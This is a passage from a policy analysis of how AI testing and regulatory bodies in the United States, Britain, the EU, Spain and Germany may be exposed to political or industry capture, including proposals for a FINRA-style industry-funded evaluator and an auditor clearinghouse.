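The White House took much more control of the centre during 2026. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, apparently in part because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

An executive order of 2 June gave an important part of the testing to other agencies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who wrote to the White House about the order, says it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

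A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential, but thought public results helped other researchers and warned companies about unsafe Chinese models.

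The centre still published some work. NIST's list of its work includes later assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, joint work with Britain's institute, and guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. If the pause applied mainly to American models, it protected American developers from embarrassment while their Chinese competitors still got bad publicity. But there can also be good security reasons for secrecy about a model's ability to attack computer networks, and outsiders can't tell whether security or protecting developers mattered more.

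The June order against Anthropic is a better guide to the centre's influence. The centre's staff seem to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's evaluations made little difference. Nobody in the government or at the companies was legally required to take the evaluations into account.

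Rasser calls a system in which unverified corporate claims determine what the government does "the very definition of capture", but it isn't necessarily capture by the definition used here. If Amazon's researchers were right about the flaw, acting on their warning may have served the public. Rasser is more convincing when he says that the government needed a trusted process for checking the claim. He proposes an agency created by statute, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture. He argues that the risk of capture is no reason to keep the present system, which has fewer protections.

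The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what companies had agreed to or what the government would do if a model failed.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

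The centre's informal reporting to a White House office became public the following month, when two former officials described it to The Associated Press, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

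Most of this looks like political capture. Politicians chose the centre's leaders, limited what it published and drew its staff closer to the president. The effects on industry were mixed. A pause in publishing probably suited most American developers, but Anthropic lost a potential ally as director and then had to take two models offline. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests it probably wasn't trying to weaken the centre by underfunding it. The request doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted strict oversight, since the centre can't force it to do anything.

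Information capture is more plausible than cruder kinds of capture. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale has sold data and testing services to frontier developers, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. The test may be excellent, and researchers can check it because it is published. But an agency with $15 million has little choice but to borrow methods from companies, and it needs enough experts of its own to recognise when a borrowed test is too easy.

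### Britain chooses security

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it soon became the largest government body of its kind. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a new team to study how criminals might use AI for fraud and child sexual abuse. Its remit narrowed only roughly, since it gained some harms as well as losing others.

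The institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so its access depends on the developers. In April 2024, five months after leading companies agreed to government testing at a summit in Britain, Politico reported that most had not yet given the institute access to their models before release. Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but its government had not published a bill when it renamed the institute.

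Access has improved since then. Transformer reports that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The institute also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

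The British and American bodies both concentrate on security, depend on voluntary access, and test models from the same companies. But the British institute has had steadier political support, and it has more than three times as many staff and a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The Associated Press puts that budget at eight times the American centre's regular $10 million, and Transformer puts it at almost six times the $15 million that includes the loan. The bodies' similar remits can't explain much of the difference in their influence, but money and political backing probably can.

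However, part of the difference may come from what the public can see. The NSA and other American agencies do some of their testing in secret, and companies choose which findings to mention in their own documents. A company might prefer to describe flaws it has already fixed.

There is little evidence that industry captured the British institute. The 2025 change came three days after Britain and the United States refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and on the same day that the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services. The timing suggests that ministers wanted good relations with Washington and with AI companies. It doesn't show that the companies asked for a different remit, and the institute has kept finding flaws in their models. The institute is more exposed to political influence because it is part of the department that promotes Britain's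 AI industry, and no law protects its role or its budget.

Developers who wanted to influence the institute could do so by controlling its access to their models. A company that disliked an evaluation could provide its next model a week late, or not at all. Staff might soften a report to protect the relationship, even if no one threatened them. A legal right to test models would change this, but adding hospitals or employers to the institute's remit wouldn't.

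### Europe's regulator has powers and a duty to promote

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, for these evaluations. It can also order a developer to fix a problem, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

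The AI Office also promotes AI. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them worked on the rules for general-purpose models. Others supported research, encouraged businesses and public services to adopt AI, and helped start-ups use European supercomputers.

The EU's AI Office both regulates frontier developers and promotes European companies. These duties conflict more for some developers than for others. Most of the frontier developers are American, and the office has more reason to go easy on Mistral, which is French, than on OpenAI. France, Germany and Italy showed a similar preference in late 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, when they argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models, partly to protect young European companies. The office is also part of the European Commission, not an independent agency, so trade disputes with the United States could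 affect its decisions even if no developer lobbied it.

Developers had a clearer chance to influence the code of practice, which explains how they can comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Campaign groups complained that the developers had special workshops with the drafters. But Meta refused to sign the finished code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so at least some developers didn't get what they wanted. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether it will use them firmly.

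In November 2025 the Commission proposed to widen the AI Office's remit to cover AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. This would add search, social media and many other uses, but it would mostly mean more dealings with companies the office already regulates, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. The wider remit would therefore offer little protection against industry capture.

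### Spain and Germany choose different regulators

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules for particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act was final. Germany's government chose an existing multi-sector regulator, the Federal Network Agency.

AESIA can recruit people who want to work only on AI, but it belongs to the ministry that also promotes Spain's digital economy. The German agency has decades of experience running hearings and defending its decisions in court. It also answers to different ministries for different industries, which, by Warrick Smith's argument, should make it less beholden to any one ministry. But its engineers know power grids and phone networks, so it still has to hire AI specialists.

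Despite their differences, Germany and Spain both divide AI oversight among several authorities. Germany's plan leaves AI in banking to the financial regulator and AI in many products to the authorities that already inspect them. Spain's 2025 draft law gives several tasks to bodies other than AESIA, the country's AI supervision agency, including the data protection agency and the Bank of Spain. Both countries also combine supervision with promotion. AESIA helps companies try out new systems, and the German bill's title mentions both promoting innovation and market surveillance.

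Neither country offers much evidence about capture yet. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the rules for high-risk uses, so the national authorities have had little to enforce. A fair comparison would need several years of decisions, and even then Germany's larger economy and older institutions would make it hard to isolate the effect of a broader mandate.

When a national authority needs to understand the model behind a product, the breadth of its own mandate hardly matters. Suppose a Spanish official suspects that a recruitment tool rejects older applicants because of a flaw in the general-purpose model it uses. The tool's seller may not know how the developer trained the model. If the official can't get the information from the developer, the AI Act allows her authority to ask the AI Office to enforce access. A German official would have to do the same. Both would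 then depend on whether the AI Office could get a full answer and recognise a misleading one.

The AI Office would in effect be a single group of specialists that many regulators consult, so a developer that won it over could influence all of them.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

The United States may instead create a narrow, industry-funded body. In April 2026 an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposed an organisation like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which the SEC supervises. Google adopted the idea in June. Hassabis made his own proposal in July and told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

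Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government version. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), technology leaders had complained about the improvised way the government was delaying new models. The body would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

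Hassabis's plan would give the body a narrow remit, both in the companies it covers and in the harms. It would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, using methods developed with government agencies and national laboratories. The leading developers would pay for it, and a board of independent technical experts would review the models. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and SpaceX's Elon Musk all praised the plan, although Altman and Musk are usually bitter rivals.

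Supporters of a FINRA-style body for AI have good practical arguments. They say Congress wouldn't need to invent a new kind of organisation, because financial regulators have refined this one for nearly a century. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making. Testing also requires expensive computing power and people who could earn far more in industry. Developers could easily pay for both, while Congress has so far given CAISI $10 million a year. A standing body with published tests would also treat companies more fairly than ad hoc letters do.

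Competitors may agree in this way because they all want predictable tests. They may also want tests that they can pass but smaller rivals can't afford, as Stigler would have expected. That second motive would be more worrying if firms had to pass the tests before selling in the United States, because the body would then control entry to the market.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the plan for the Council on Foreign Relations. They thought a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but worried about its funding. The closest comparison they found was credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to reduce this risk by giving public members a majority on its board. But public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that the board's priorities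 may shift as a result.

The FDA is an example of how industry funding can influence even an agency with strong powers. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and must then report whether it met its deadlines. Companies get regular evidence of how quickly the agency reviews drugs, but nobody can produce an equally simple figure for the harm it prevented, so the fees may encourage the agency to put speed ahead of care.

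Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that developers could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral money would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This division is sensible because a developer gains more from a lenient definition than from a cheap computer. Neutral money still has to be found, and the obvious source is Congress.

They also doubted that the public would trust a body that "measures only what companies and security agencies fear" and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. This is an argument for covering more kinds of harm, not more sectors. If a body also studied privacy, privacy groups would read its reports and complain if it went easy on a developer. A body that tests only for biological weapons risks has a much smaller audience, and much of what it finds will be secret.

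A pre-release test can't show how a model will affect employment or inequality, because those effects depend on how thousands of companies use it. If the testing body were also responsible for those effects, it might neglect weapons and cyberattacks, much as Britain's Financial Services Authority neglected banks' risks. Another agency could study jobs and privacy, and the testers could publish more of their methods. This would address some of the concern about trust without making the same experts responsible for everything.

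### The weak point in federal supervision

The plans rely on the SEC to protect the body from capture. Fortune (2026) explains that the SEC was suggested because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The choice was not based on knowledge of AI. The SEC's staff understand brokers well enough to notice when FINRA is too lenient, but they would struggle to tell whether a test for biological risk was too easy. The body would then know more than its supervisor, just as developers know more than a poorly staffed regulator. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can also probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, so its supervision would expose the body to political influence.

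The Constitution may nevertheless require close supervision. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that a private body can generally help regulate unwilling companies only if public officials keep the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that barred a developer from the market would probably face the same objection. But if the SEC must review every important decision, the body loses much of the speed that made it attractive.

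A voluntary body would avoid most of this trouble because nobody has to join, but it would have to keep its members happy. The Standards Authority that developers are planning would be the clearest example of this weakness.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, proposes an alternative in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each model. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't choose who tested them, whereas Ball's plan for competing private regulators would let them choose.

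Suppose three auditors would miss a dangerous flaw 10%, 20% and 60% of the time. A developer that cares only about passing will choose the third, so the flaw gets through 60% of the time. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the flaw gets through 30% of the time on average. The benefit should grow over time, because careful auditors would no longer lose work to careless ones. The benefit would be much smaller if all three had learned their methods from the same developers and tended to miss the same flaws. Because the proposed fees are opt-in, a developer that disliked its assigned auditors could probably stop paying.
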